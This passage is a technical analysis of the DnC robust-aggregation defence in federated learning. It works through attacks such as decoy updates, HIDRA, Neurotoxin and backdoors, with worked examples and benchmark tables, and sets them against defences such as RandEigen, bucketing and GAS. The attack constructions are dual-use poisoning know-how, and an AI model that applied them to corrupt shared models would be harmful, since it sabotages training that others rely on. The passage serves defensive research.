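BAPerturb, Zhao and colleagues' own attack, did the most damage to DnC. The attacker uses the angle between an update and the previous global update to estimate the boundary of the region in which an aggregation rule accepts updates. The attacker then takes an update near that boundary and flips the signs of some of its coordinates. Because an honest client could have sent the original update, the altered one looks ordinary by many measures.

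Under this attack, DnC kept 15.4% accuracy on CIFAR10, 50.7% on MNIST and 56.8% on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images. Multi-Krum did better on all three, with 54.4%, 86.5% and 87.5%. The advantage DnC showed over Multi-Krum in 2021 does not extend to every untargeted attack, even on MNIST, where both rules had done reasonably well before.

Yue, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, obtained a more favourable result with 30 clients and 100 rounds of training. On Fashion-MNIST, DnC was fairly robust to three untargeted attacks as long as fewer than half the clients were malicious. The attacks were Min-Max; sign flipping, in which each malicious client reverses its own update; and inner product manipulation, in which malicious clients send a negative multiple of the honest mean.

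Those attacks resemble the 2021 ones because the malicious clients push against honest training and, in two of the attacks, all send identical updates. The federation's data were again heterogeneous, so the results don't replicate the IID experiments, but they support the view that DnC handles such attacks well. They also cover larger malicious shares than the 20% tested in 2021.

### Backdoor attacks

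Yue and colleagues also tested targeted attacks, which the 2021 experiments did not include. They found DnC vulnerable to both of the attacks they tried, 3DFed and Neurotoxin. They stress that a rule that resists untargeted attacks can still fail against targeted ones.

Neurotoxin trains the malicious model on poisoned data but restricts its changes to the coordinates where honest updates are smallest. Honest clients rarely change those coordinates, so they are less likely to undo the attack. If the attacker changes few enough coordinates, a random sample of coordinates may also miss most of the change.

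3DFed limits the length of the malicious update while training the backdoor, adds noise to conceal it, and has some malicious clients send decoy models. The decoys are meant to mislead defences that reduce updates to a few dimensions, as DnC does by projecting them onto a line. DnC discards a fixed number of clients, so each decoy it removes can let another malicious client through.

Yue and colleagues define attack impact as a change in test accuracy for both kinds of attack, and they report DnC's results in plots. They therefore do not give a backdoor success rate for DnC, which is the share of inputs with the trigger that the model misclassifies as the attacker wishes. That rate would be more useful, because a successful backdoor can leave ordinary accuracy almost unchanged.

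More generally, DnC is likely to struggle with backdoors because it can miss small malicious offsets. In the fifty-client example, malicious updates with an offset of 3 add 0.16 × 9 = 1.44 to the variance in the direction of the offset. This is less than the 2 that chance produces, so DnC keeps all ten malicious clients and the aggregate shifts by 0.75. Honest gradients would eventually oppose a shift of this size in an untargeted attack, but they may not in a backdoor attack.

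Honest clients' updates do little to counteract a backdoor, because their data contain no triggers and the model's error on those data hardly changes if it learns to respond to one. Small shifts can then add up over many rounds without lowering accuracy, so the 2021 argument for ignoring them does not apply.

An adaptive backdoor attack would be a stronger test than either of the two attacks Yue and colleagues used. Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hammer and Anvil*, built such attacks against Krum, norm bounding (which limits the length of each update) and median-of-means (which averages updates in groups and takes the median of those averages). They divided CIFAR10 at random among 20 clients, so the data were IID, and gave the attacker full knowledge of the honest updates and the aggregation rule.

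The attacker looks for the largest update that the rule still accepts in the direction of the backdoor. One or two malicious clients out of 20 broke each of the three defences. The 2021 adaptive attack on DnC already does the same kind of search, so turning it into a backdoor attack would only require a new direction, obtained by training on poisoned data.

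## Malicious updates spread over several directions

Each pass of DnC scores updates along one direction. Nearly every attack in the 2021 tests pushed in one direction, so a single pass was enough. If malicious clients send updates at right angles to each other, one extreme update can determine the principal direction, and DnC then misses the other malicious updates.

### An extreme update as a decoy

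Suppose ten clients take part in a round and two are malicious. All eight honest clients send 1 as their first coordinate. Their second coordinates are 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0, 0, −0.1, −0.1 and −0.2, so the honest mean is (1, 0). One malicious client, the decoy, sends (1, 200). The other, the saboteur, sends (−4, 0). The server uses both coordinates, makes one pass and discards two clients.

The decoy shifts the overall mean to (0.5, 20). The variance is about 3,600 along the vertical axis and 2.25 along the horizontal, so the principal direction is almost exactly vertical.

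| Client | Update | Projection | Outlier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy | (1, 200) | 180.00 | 32,400 |
| Honest | (1, −0.2) | −20.20 | 408.0 |
| Honest, two clients | (1, −0.1) | −20.10 | 404.0 |
| Saboteur | (−4, 0) | −20.01 | 400.5 |
| Honest, two clients | (1, 0) | −20.00 | 399.9 |
| Honest, two clients | (1, 0.1) | −19.90 | 396.0 |
| Honest | (1, 0.2) | −19.80 | 392.0 |

The server discards the decoy and the honest client that sent (1, −0.2). The average of the other eight has a first coordinate of (7 − 4)/8 = 0.375 instead of 1. The saboteur distorts the first coordinate, which hardly affects the scores. Raising the filtering fraction c would help little, because the server would have to discard five of the ten clients to remove the saboteur.

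Recomputing the principal direction solves the problem. With the decoy gone, the variance is 2.47 along the horizontal axis and 0.013 along the vertical one. The saboteur's score is now 19.8, compared with about 0.3 for each honest client, so the server discards the saboteur's update and returns (1, 0).

The trick works only if the decoy is much more extreme than the saboteur. If the decoy had sent (1, 5), the two malicious updates would have been equally far from the honest mean. The principal direction would then have run from one to the other, and both would have scored about 12.5, compared with at most 0.02 for honest clients. Choudhary and colleagues prove a version of this for two equal groups of attackers at right angles.

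### A test on real gradients

Choudhary and colleagues tested a decoy attack on DnC in an appendix, after reviewers noted that the main experiments omitted DnC. They ran DnC for one aggregation step on 1,000 coordinates of the gradients from a network training on CIFAR10, with 20% of the updates malicious.

They first drew a random vector of zeros and ones, then formed a second by swapping the zeros and ones. With four coordinates, for example, the two might be (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1). Each coordinate is zero in one of the two vectors, so the vectors remain at right angles in any sample of coordinates the server draws, and extra passes with fresh samples do not help.

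One malicious update, the decoy, lay along the first vector at β times the average distance of honest updates from their mean. The other malicious updates lay along the second vector at 2% of the decoy's distance. DnC kept all of the others at every β tested, and the bias grew with β. In a round of 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, discarding 20 would remove the decoy and 19 honest clients. The remaining 80 would include 19 malicious clients, giving a bias of about 0.005β times the average honest distance.

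The appendix reports only the bias at this single step. It gives no training accuracy, so it does not show how much a model would degrade over a full run.

Choudhary and colleagues conclude that an attacker can make the bias as large as they like. This is correct, but the decoy's distance from the honest mean has to grow with the square of the saboteur's. In the ten-client example, moving both malicious updates 20 times as far from the honest mean gives (1, 4,000) and (−99, 0). The principal direction then tilts enough for the saboteur's score to exceed every honest client's, and DnC discards both malicious updates. If the decoy instead sends (1, 80,000), DnC keeps the saboteur's update at (−99, 0), and the first coordinate of the aggregate falls to −11.5.

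### Clipping long updates

A decoy this extreme is easy to weaken with norm clipping, in which the server picks a maximum length τ and shrinks every longer update to that length without changing its direction. Li and colleagues set τ to the median length of the round's updates, which a malicious minority cannot move outside the range of honest lengths. They clip before grouping updates by angle, but a server could also clip before running DnC, although the published DnC algorithm does not include this step.

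The median length in the ten-client example is about 1. Clipping to length 1 turns the decoy into (0.005, 1) and the saboteur into (−1, 0). Their scores are then about 0.75 and 2.7, compared with at most 0.12 for honest clients. DnC discards both and returns (0.99, 0).

Clipping limits the damage from decoys but does not prevent decoy attacks. In the earlier example with fifty clients, ten of them malicious, suppose the honest mean is short, so honest updates have a length of about 10. Five attackers act as decoys and send the honest mean plus an offset of 10. The other five send the honest mean plus 9 at right angles to that offset and 1.1 along it, which brings their projections close to zero. None of these updates is unusually long. DnC discards the five decoys and five honest clients, and the aggregate shifts by about 1.1, only slightly more than the 0.9 attackers achieve by all pushing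 in one direction.

Fenaux and colleagues used backdoor attacks to show that clipping is weak on its own. They class both norm bounding and outlier detection as defences against large deviations, which suggests that combining clipping with DnC still lets small deviations through. To counter small deviations, they fine-tune the global model on a small clean dataset after aggregation. In their tests, the best combinations of the two kinds of defence withstood every backdoor attack, using 2,000 clean examples for fine-tuning.

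### Iterative filtering

An iterative filter removes updates in stages and recomputes the principal direction each time:

1. Compute the mean and the principal direction of the remaining updates.
2. If the variance along that direction is below a threshold, return the mean.
3. Otherwise, remove or down-weight the updates with the highest outlier scores and go back to step 1.

Some versions of step 3 remove updates at random, as Sever does. Others multiply each update's weight by one minus the ratio of its score to the highest score. Filtering can take up to 2εn rounds, since each malicious client may need its own round if they all push at right angles to each other.

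The threshold is a multiple of σ², the largest variance of the honest updates in any direction. Choudhary and colleagues cite multiples from √20 (about 4.5) to 9. In the ten-client example σ² is 0.015, so a multiple of 9 gives a threshold of 0.135. The largest variance among the remaining updates is about 3,600 at first, 2.47 after the decoy is removed, and 0.015 after the saboteur is removed. The filter then stops because the variance is below the threshold, and all eight honest clients remain if none was randomly removed along the way.

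The stopping rule limits the bias. By the earlier bound of √(εV/(1 − ε)), the remaining malicious clients shift the average by at most 1.5σ if the largest variance V is 9σ² and ε is 0.2. Removing a fraction q of the honest clients shifts the honest mean by at most √(q/(1 − q))σ, or 0.5σ if q is 0.2. These two bounds add up to about 2σ, regardless of the number of coordinates. In general, the bound is of order √ε·σ, without the median's extra factor of √d.

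*Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* used iterative filtering against Byzantine clients in 2018. The original filter estimates one fixed mean, but during training, Byzantine clients can use information from earlier rounds to influence later ones. The paper therefore proves an error bound that holds for all possible model parameters at once.

The number of coordinates still matters because it affects σ, which describes the honest updates that the server actually receives. In the fifty-client example, forty honest updates have a variance of about 2.5 in some directions by chance, while ten attackers with a common offset of 10 raise the variance to 16. The filter would act with a threshold of 4.5 × 2.5 ≈ 11, but with a threshold of 9 × 2.5 = 22.5 it would stop immediately, leaving all ten attackers in and a shift of 2.0. DnC would have removed all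 ten because it always discards a fixed number of updates.

Thresholds in theoretical work can be much higher. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* sets one that includes a factor of about d log d/(εn), to allow for worst-case chance variation. For this example, it comes to more than 600. The paper's error bound for the filter has one term for the attackers, which does not depend on d, and another for the limited amount of data, which depends on d and remains even if nobody attacks.

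A server can also filter without a threshold. The covariance bound-agnostic filter (CAF) in *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* needs only an upper limit m, below n/2, on the number of malicious clients. It gives every client a weight of 1 and reduces the weights round by round until their sum is below n − 2m. It then returns the mean from the round in which the largest variance was lowest. In the ten-client example, CAF eliminates the decoy in the first round and the saboteur in the second. The largest variance is lowest in the third round, so the server returns that round's mean, (1, 0), which includes all eight honest clients.

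*From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) bounds CAF's squared bias by a term of order m/(n − 2m) times the largest variance of honest updates in any direction. Many guarantees for other robust rules use the variance summed over all coordinates. When honest updates vary about equally in every direction, that sum is about d times the largest variance, so CAF's bound on the bias is smaller by a factor of up to √d.

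### Splitting updates into chunks

Implementations of iterative filters often cut each update into chunks of about 1,000 coordinates, filter each chunk separately and join the results. This keeps the covariance matrices small. Lee and colleagues measured about 35 seconds per training step with chunks of 1,000 coordinates and 263 seconds with chunks of 5,000.

Chunking saves time but brings back the dependence on dimension, because attackers can bias every chunk by as much as its threshold allows. HIDRA, an attack by Choudhary and colleagues, exploits this weakness. In each chunk, all malicious clients send the same values, opposite to the honest mean and just close enough to keep the variance below the threshold. If 20% of clients are malicious and the threshold is √20 times the honest variance, the malicious values are offset by about 4.5σ and bias the chunk by about 0.9σ, where σ now refers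 to one chunk.

The biases in different chunks are at right angles, so their squares add. For a million coordinates in 1,000 chunks, the total bias is 0.9σ × √1,000 ≈ 29σ. With a fixed chunk size, the bias grows with √d, as it does for the median. Chunking still has an advantage over fully coordinate-wise rules, because it multiplies the bias by √(d/1,000), or about 32 for a million coordinates, instead of √d = 1,000.

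The experiments used 100 clients with IID data, 20 of them malicious, and the server filtered updates in chunks of 1,000 coordinates. The table gives the accuracy lost to HIDRA in percentage points.

| Data | Coordinates | Attackers see all honest updates | Attackers see only their own clients' data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 320,000 | 87 | 86 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 320,000 | 70 | 65 |
| CIFAR10 | 1,700,000 | 62 | 26 |

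Under HIDRA, accuracy on MNIST fell from 94% to 7%, below the 10% expected from random guessing. Older attacks did little damage in the same setting because the filter removed their updates. HIDRA had almost the same effect on no-regret filtering, a related method that adjusts the clients' weights more gradually.

Most of HIDRA's effect depends on chunking. Over 1,000 chunks, the malicious offsets add up to about 144σ in one common direction. If honest chunks vary independently, a filter that examines whole updates would easily find the attackers, and so would DnC.

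Choudhary and colleagues argue that the computational problem behind chunking is fundamental. They prove that a server could use the output of a dimension-independent aggregation rule to find the principal direction of certain sets of updates with little extra work. But this only means that such a rule cannot be much faster than finding a principal direction. With 100 clients, a server can find that direction from the inner products of whole updates, so it does not need chunks.

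### RandEigen

Lee and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on HIDRA, designed an iterative filter called RandEigen that avoids chunks and does not need to know the honest variance. One round of aggregation works as follows:

1. Multiply every update by a random matrix to shorten it from d numbers to k = 100 ln d. For d = 260,000, k is about 1,250.
2. Estimate the principal direction of the shortened updates and the variance along it by power iteration.
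3. Stop if this variance differs from the previous round's by no more than one part in 100,000.
4. Otherwise, remove each client with a probability equal to the absolute value of its projection divided by the largest such value, and return to step 2.
5. After stopping, average the full updates of the remaining clients.

The server also stops after 2εn rounds, or when no more than (1 − 5ε)n clients remain.

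RandEigen's running time is of order nd log d, which is nearly linear in the size of the input. It was about 15 times faster than ordinary iterative filtering for updates with 1,000 coordinates, and more than 300 times faster for updates with about 9,000. With the image networks, it took 2 to 3 seconds per step, while the chunked filter took 32 to 42 seconds and a plain average took less than 0.01.

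These speed-ups are relative to filters that work with covariance matrices. For 100 clients and k = 1,250, the projection alone takes about 12 times as many multiplications as computing all the inner products between the full updates exactly.

Lee and colleagues call it the first near-linear rule with a near-optimal bias bound, but Choudhary and colleagues had listed two earlier candidates. The first takes time of order nd/ε⁶, and the factor 1/ε⁶ exceeds 15,000 at ε = 0.2. It also relies on an optimization solver that Choudhary and colleagues considered unavailable for large d. The second has a running time of nd times a power of log d, but its analysis assumes some knowledge of how many directions the attackers use.

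### RandEigen's results under attack

The abstract reports success against ten attacks, but it counts HIDRA twice, once on images and once on text, so there are nine different attacks. The table gives some of the results when 20% of clients are malicious. The text task is to classify the sentiment of film reviews with BERT, a language model with about 134 million parameters.

| Attack and data | Measure | No defence | Chunked filter | RandEigen |
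|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIDRA, MNIST | Accuracy | 10.0% | 9.8% | 93.4% |
| HIDRA, Fashion-MNIST | Accuracy | 8.8% | 10.1% | 76.8% |
| HIDRA, text | Accuracy | 44.8% | 43.7% | 92.7% |
| Trimmed-mean attack, MNIST | Accuracy | 14.7% | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| Targeted model poisoning, MNIST | Attack success | 100% | 30.0% | 10.0% |
| Embedding backdoor, text | Attack success | 100% | 9.1% | 6.6% |

Two other backdoor attacks on images succeeded on 20% to 35% of triggered inputs without a defence, and on 3% to 14% with RandEigen. The chunked filter did about as well. RandEigen also reduced the success rate of two data-poisoning attacks on centralized training from about 90% to below 5%. The ninth attack writes a backdoor directly into the model's weights, and its success rate fell from 94% to at most 2.5%. When there were no attackers, RandEigen lowered accuracy by at most 2 points.

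(The timings for BERT are hard to interpret. Its updates are about 500 times as long as the image networks', yet the chunked filter took about the same time per step with 20 clients as it did on images with 100. The server may have filtered only some of BERT's parameters.)

RandEigen's main advantage over the chunked filter is its resistance to HIDRA, but HIDRA targets chunks and fixed thresholds, which RandEigen does not use. The other eight attacks were not designed to evade RandEigen either. A stronger test would use attackers who know RandEigen's rules and keep their common offset just below the noise, as in the adaptive attack on DnC.

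### What the bound leaves out

The theorem behind RandEigen assumes that ε is at most 1/12, or about 8 malicious clients in 100. Lee and colleagues report that the method kept working up to ε = 0.33, but the theorem does not cover their tests at ε = 0.2. At that value, one of the safeguards also disappears because (1 − 5ε)n is zero, so the server could keep removing clients until none remained.

The bound is loose, and "near-optimal" is accurate only for its dependence on d. It limits the expected bias to √20(2/ε + 2)σ, which does not depend on d but grows as the number of attackers falls. The limit is about 116σ at ε = 1/12, 188σ at 0.05 and 903σ at 0.01, whereas the usual bound for iterative filters shrinks with √ε. In the fifty-client example with four attackers, it would permit a bias of well over 100, although honest updates lie only about 10 from their mean.

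It is also a bound on the average over the server's random choices, so the bias in a particular round can be larger. In the proof, the probability that the random projection distorts a client's removal probability by more than 0.11 is only bounded by 8/d^0.225. This bound is 48% for the image networks and about 12% for BERT, and lowering it to 1% would take about eight trillion coordinates. The real distortion is probably much smaller, but the theorem does not prove that.

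The argument for the convergence check also has a gap. Lee and colleagues show that the largest variance falls on average as long as the attackers have a large effect, and infer that if two successive values are equal, the effect must be small. But a value that falls on average can still stay level in a single round. *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning* (2025), which uses RandEigen to remove hidden marks that clients have planted in a model, describes the check as a heuristic.

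In practice, the check may also stop the filtering too late. In the ten-client example, the first two rounds remove the decoy and the saboteur. The largest variance then drops from 2.47 to 0.015, and RandEigen continues because this drop is too large to count as convergence. The third round removes both honest clients at ±0.2 and, with probability one half, each of the four at ±0.1. A filter with a threshold, or CAF, would have returned the mean of all eight honest clients. The result here is still (1, 0) or close to it, because the honest clients nearly agree. With 100 honest clients and normally distributed projections, each round would remove nearly 30% of them.

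Lee and colleagues exclude from their analysis attacks that achieve their aim without biasing any single step much, so the bound does not cover small shifts that accumulate over many rounds. Recomputing the principal direction does not reveal these shifts either if they are weaker than the noise in honest clients' updates.

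## When honest clients hold different data

The decoy attack needs a malicious client whose update is extreme enough to determine the principal direction. When clients hold different data, an honest client can have the same effect. For example, a children's hospital in a federation of general hospitals may send updates that differ from the other hospitals' updates in the same way every round. If such differences are larger than the attackers' offset, DnC can discard the unusual honest clients and keep the attackers.

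### An example with unusual honest clients

Suppose six honest clients send (1, 0), two honest clients with unusual data send (1, 5), and two malicious clients send (−1, 0). The server uses both coordinates, makes one pass and discards two clients. The overall mean is (0.6, 1). The variance is 4.0 vertically and 0.64 horizontally, so the principal direction is nearly vertical.

| Clients | Update | Projection | Outlier score |
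|---|---|---|---|
| Two honest, unusual data | (1, 5) | 4.02 | 16.2 |
| Two malicious | (−1, 0) | −1.18 | 1.4 |
| Six honest | (1, 0) | −0.95 | 0.9 |

The server discards the two unusual honest clients and averages the rest, which gives (0.5, 0). The honest mean is (1, 1.25), so the bias is 1.35. The plain average, (0.6, 1), has a bias of only 0.47.

The remedies for decoys help less here. If the server discards four clients instead of two, it removes both attackers but still loses the unusual clients, and it returns (1, 0). Recomputing the principal direction after each removal gives the same result. The honest clients' variance along the vertical axis is 4.7, and an iterative filter whose threshold allows for that variance would stop immediately and return the plain average. Clipping every update to the median length of 1 makes DnC discard the attackers, but it also shrinks the unusual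 clients' updates to a fifth of their length. The aggregate is then (0.80, 0.25), with a bias of 1.02.

The separation lemma does not apply in this example. Because the honest clients disagree, σ is about 2.2. Even the printed threshold then requires a gap of about 12, but the actual gap is 2.4.

Differences among honest clients also let attackers use larger offsets without being caught. In the earlier example with fifty clients, ten of them malicious, DnC caught any common offset longer than about 3.5, because chance alone produced a variance of only about 2. Now suppose that five of the forty honest clients have unusual data that shifts their updates by 20 in some direction, which makes the variance along that direction about 35. Attackers who shift their updates by L at right angles to it add a variance of 0.16L², so they can raise L to nearly 15. The aggregate then shifts by 3.7 instead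 of 0.9, and the server also loses the five unusual clients' updates.

Honest updates differ because each client computes its gradient on a random batch of its data and because the clients' data differ. Larger batches and momentum reduce the variation from random batches. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) point out in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* that these methods do not reduce the variation from differences between the clients' data.

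The same paper proves that if a share ε of clients is malicious, then for any algorithm there are problems on which the squared length of the final gradient stays at least of order εζ², however long training runs. Here ζ is the typical distance between an honest client's expected gradient and the average over honest clients. The limit exists because the server cannot tell whether a strange update comes from an attacker or from an honest client with rare data.

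Karimireddy and colleagues show that a server can avoid this limit if the differences between honest clients' gradients shrink in proportion to the honest mean gradient. This happens when the model is large enough to fit every client's data at once. DnC may still face the limit, because if the server discards the same honest clients in every round, the model never learns their data and their gradients stay large.

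### The cost when nobody attacks

If the two malicious clients in the example were honest, the honest mean would be (1, 1), but DnC would still discard their updates and return (1, 0). As long as the updates keep this pattern, the second parameter never changes, and the model never learns what those two clients need that parameter for.

Karimireddy and colleagues divided an imbalanced MNIST dataset among 20 honest clients who held different digits. Plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy. Three rules older than DnC ignored rare digits and did worse, with Krum at 89.9%, the geometric median at 82.6% and the coordinate-wise median at 80.4%. The experiment did not include DnC, but it would lower accuracy in a similar way wherever clients with rare digits stand out along the principal direction.

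Attackers can cause the same harm without sending anything unusual. In the mimic attack from the same paper, every malicious client copies one honest client, so no filter can distinguish the copies from the original. If the two attackers in the example copy (1, 0), DnC again returns (1, 0). On balanced but heterogeneous MNIST data, five mimics among 25 clients reduced accuracy to 37.3% with Krum and 64.3% with the coordinate-wise median, while plain averaging still reached 92.7%.

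Some evidence suggests that DnC loses little accuracy when all clients are honest. On FEMNIST, where each client is one writer, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr report 86.6% accuracy for DnC without attackers, compared with 86.7% for the trimmed mean, 77.1% for the median and 69.3% for Krum. So discarding about a fifth of the writers in each round hardly affected overall accuracy, perhaps because writers are unusual in many different ways and the server discards different ones each time. But overall accuracy is a poor measure of harm to a minority, since it would fall by only 2 points if 5% of writers lost 40 points.

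### The FEMNIST results

FEMNIST has 62 classes (digits and upper- and lower-case letters) and 3,400 writers with about 200 images each. The server drew 60 clients in each of 1,500 rounds, and 20% of clients were malicious. Clients computed gradients on all their data at once, so batch sampling caused none of the differences between honest clients' gradients.

The table gives each rule's accuracy under the worst attack that Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tried on it.

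| Rule | No attack | Attacker knows honest updates | Attacker does not know them |
|---|---|---|---|
| DnC | 86.6% | 7.3% | 73.9% |
| Trimmed mean | 86.7% | 57.0% | 61.5% |
| Median | 77.1% | 46.9% | 57.3% |
| Bulyan | 86.1% | 45.1% | 45.6% |
| Krum | 69.3% | 39.3% | 61.3% |
| AFA | 84.6% | 7.6% | 9.3% |
| Multi-Krum | 86.6% | 7.1% | 7.1% |

Against the stronger attacker, DnC was among the worst rules. Its accuracy fell by 79.3 points under Min-Sum, which keeps malicious updates within the spread of honest ones, and by 78.6 points under the adaptive attack. Against the weaker attacker, DnC was the best rule, losing at most 12.7 points. The paper names Krum as the best earlier rule in that case, with 66.4% accuracy, but that figure subtracts a loss of 2.9 points instead of the 8.0 points Krum lost under Min-Sum. Krum's worst accuracy is therefore 61.3%, slightly below the trimmed mean's, and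 DnC's lead over the best earlier rule grows from 7.5 points to 12.4.

DnC may have weaknesses these tests missed. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr left out the Fang and LIE attacks because they said both were strictly weaker on FEMNIST than all their own attacks. Their results for other aggregation rules contradict this. When the attacker knew the honest updates, Fang lowered Bulyan's accuracy by 38.9 points and LIE lowered it by 32.0, while their own Min-Max attack lowered it by only 20.1.

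They say DnC fails because honest FEMNIST gradients do not point in a single direction, so it cannot reliably detect the malicious ones. This fits the fifty-client example, which may also explain why Min-Max, a close relative of Min-Sum, lowered DnC's accuracy by only 13.8 points. As in that example, DnC tends to catch either all of a set of identical malicious updates or none, so two similar attacks can have very different effects if DnC catches one and misses the other.

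### How realistic the two attackers are

An attacker who wants to use the honest updates would have to intercept them from about 48 devices in each round and compose the malicious updates before the round closes. This is especially hard in a federation like FEMNIST's, where the server draws different clients every round.

With IID data, the weaker attacker can estimate the honest updates well. On CIFAR10 with Alexnet, having to estimate them reduced the tailored attack's impact on Multi-Krum by only 1.5 points. On FEMNIST, data from a dozen writers doesn't represent the other 48 well, and having to estimate reduced Min-Sum's impact on DnC from 79.3 points to 11.7.

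DnC's good result therefore depends heavily on the attacker's ignorance, which the attacker may be able to reduce. An attacker who controls 20% of 3,400 devices has the data of 680 writers, not only those drawn in the current round. For a common task such as handwriting, the attacker could also collect data elsewhere. An operator who cannot rule this out should give more weight to the 7.3% than to the 73.9%. The trimmed mean depends much less on secrecy, since its worst loss was 29.7 points when the attacker had full knowledge and 25.2 points when the attacker did not.

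### Bucketing and resampling

One proposed remedy is bucketing, which groups clients at random, as in the privacy scheme described earlier. The updates in each bucket are averaged, so the server filters vectors that are more alike. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that buckets of s clients divide the variance among honest inputs by s, but they can multiply the share of inputs that are contaminated by malicious clients by s.

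Bucketing hurts DnC more than it helps. With 20% of clients malicious and buckets of two, up to 40% of buckets are contaminated. Averaging an attacker with an honest client halves the gap, while σ falls only by a factor of √2. The repaired separation condition requires a gap of 19.4σ at 40% contamination, compared with 9.1σ at 20%. In units of the original updates' σ, the required gap therefore rises from 9.1σ to about 27σ.

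In the ten-client example, 38% of draws pair each unusual client and each attacker with an ordinary honest client. The buckets are then (1, 2.5) twice, (0, 0) twice and (1, 0) once. DnC discards the two at (1, 2.5) and returns (0.33, 0), which is worse than the (0.5, 0) it returned without bucketing.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tried resampling, an earlier version of the method, on FEMNIST. Karimireddy and colleagues report that the two versions perform identically. The table gives the attack impact on DnC in percentage points.

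| Attack | Updates known: DnC | With resampling | Updates unknown: DnC | With resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best attack tailored to another rule | 48.1 | 79.3 | 12.7 | 77.5 |
| Min-Max | 13.8 | 80.5 | 9.3 | 79.1 |
| Min-Sum | 79.3 | 45.9 | 11.7 | 43.4 |
| Adaptive attack on DnC | 78.6 | 77.6 | 10.2 | 70.6 |

Resampling helped DnC substantially only against the Min-Sum attack with full knowledge. DnC had resisted the weaker attacker without resampling, but failed badly with it. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr attribute this to the larger number of malicious updates that the server processes. They do not report how many updates went into each average, or whether the server discarded more of the averages to compensate. If it still discarded only 20%, many averages containing malicious updates would have remained even if the server had ranked them perfectly.

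Bucketing did better in the paper that introduced it. On the imbalanced MNIST without attackers, buckets of two raised accuracy from 80.4% to 95.6% with the coordinate-wise median and from 82.6% to 97.3% with the geometric median. Against the mimic attack, they raised the geometric median's accuracy from 78.9% to 91.2%. Most of the harm in these tests came from rules ignoring unusual clients, a problem that bucketing directly reduces.

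### Gradient splitting

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Data via Gradient Splitting*, propose a method called GAS that can use DnC or another robust rule as a component. It has four steps:

1. Divide the coordinates at random into p groups.
2. Run the robust rule on each group separately to get a reference value for that group.
3. Score each client by its distance from the reference in each group, added up over all groups.
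4. Average the full updates of the n − m clients with the lowest scores.

GAS uses the pieces only to score clients and then keeps or excludes each client as a whole, unlike the chunked filters that HIDRA attacks.

DnC had some of its best results on heterogeneous data. Liu and colleagues divided the CIFAR-10 images unevenly among 50 clients using a Dirichlet distribution, which gives each client a random share of each class. They set the parameter that controls how even the shares are to a moderate 0.5. With 20% of clients malicious, unmodified DnC kept between 53.7% and 61.1% accuracy under six attacks, and under each attack it beat the other five unmodified rules. Lowering the parameter to 0.3, which makes the shares less even, reduced DnC's accuracy under the LIE attack only from 61.1% to 60.0%, while Multi-Krum's fell from 37.0% to 12.2%.

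These results suggest that moderate heterogeneity alone does not make DnC vulnerable to LIE. Heterogeneity is therefore a less likely explanation for the loss of nearly 40 points to LIE in Zhao and colleagues' 2026 experiments, although the two set-ups differ in many other ways.

DnC was far less reliable on FEMNIST and on a 12-class subset of ImageNet. The table gives accuracy with DnC alone and inside GAS. Bit flipping is another name for sign flipping, and IPM stands for inner product manipulation. In label flipping, malicious clients train on wrong labels.

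| Attack | FEMNIST, DnC | FEMNIST, GAS | ImageNet-12, DnC | ImageNet-12, GAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit flipping | 8.9% | 84.7% | 54.9% | 65.2% |
| Label flipping | 77.7% | 85.4% | 5.6% | 63.0% |
| LIE | 78.5% | 82.5% | 58.0% | 64.4% |
| Min-Max | 8.3% | 74.4% | 58.1% | 65.0% |
| Min-Sum | 74.2% | 75.4% | 60.4% | 65.4% |
| IPM | 74.7% | 82.7% | 60.0% | 65.0% |

On FEMNIST, Min-Max made DnC fail and Min-Sum did little harm, the reverse of the 2021 result. This supports the idea that small differences between attacks determine whether DnC catches every attacker or none, so a good result against one attack is weak evidence that DnC will withstand similar ones.

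Liu and colleagues list c = 4 for DnC, which complicates the comparison. Under the 2021 formula, a server that assumes 20% of clients are malicious would discard 80% of them, leaving only about four of the roughly 18 clients per round on FEMNIST. But the paper describes DnC as aggregating at least n − m updates, so the experiments may have defined c differently.

GAS improved DnC in 23 of the 24 combinations of dataset and attack, though the gains on CIFAR-10 were below one point. Bucketing lowered DnC's CIFAR-10 accuracy under five of the six attacks, by up to 6.0 points.

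Yet GAS does not solve the ten-client example. If each coordinate forms its own group and DnC is the robust rule, the references are 1 and 0. The unusual honest clients have a total distance of 5 from these references, compared with 2 for the attackers, so GAS also discards those honest clients and returns (0.5, 0).

Scoring by distance also brings back a weakness of Krum. In the original fifty-client example, the attackers could all send the honest mean plus the same offset, spread evenly over all coordinates and slightly shorter than 10. They would then be closer to the reference than honest clients in nearly every group. GAS would keep all ten attackers, and its aggregate would shift by almost 2.5, compared with about 0.9 for DnC alone. Liu and colleagues tested GAS only against existing attacks, none designed to evade it.

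### Learning the clients' weights

Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, criticise rules that remove suspected attackers and then weight the remaining clients equally. Some labels may be rare among those clients, and equal weights don't correct this. Their method, FedLAW, learns a weight for each client along with the model. It limits how many clients can have non-zero weights and how large any weight can be. Each round requires two exchanges with the clients, because the server tries out an update and then collects their losses and gradients at the new model to adjust the weights.

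In a CIFAR10 experiment with 200 clients, 40% of which flipped labels, FedLAW reached 70.5% accuracy and the next-best rule reached 62.2%. Parsa and colleagues did not include DnC in the comparison.

FedLAW probably doesn't protect unusual clients. It chooses weights that minimise the weighted average of the clients' losses, which favours clients whose loss is already low. A minority that the model fits poorly has a high loss, so this part of the objective reduces its weight. The cap on weights limits this effect but doesn't reverse it.

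### Subspaces learned from past rounds

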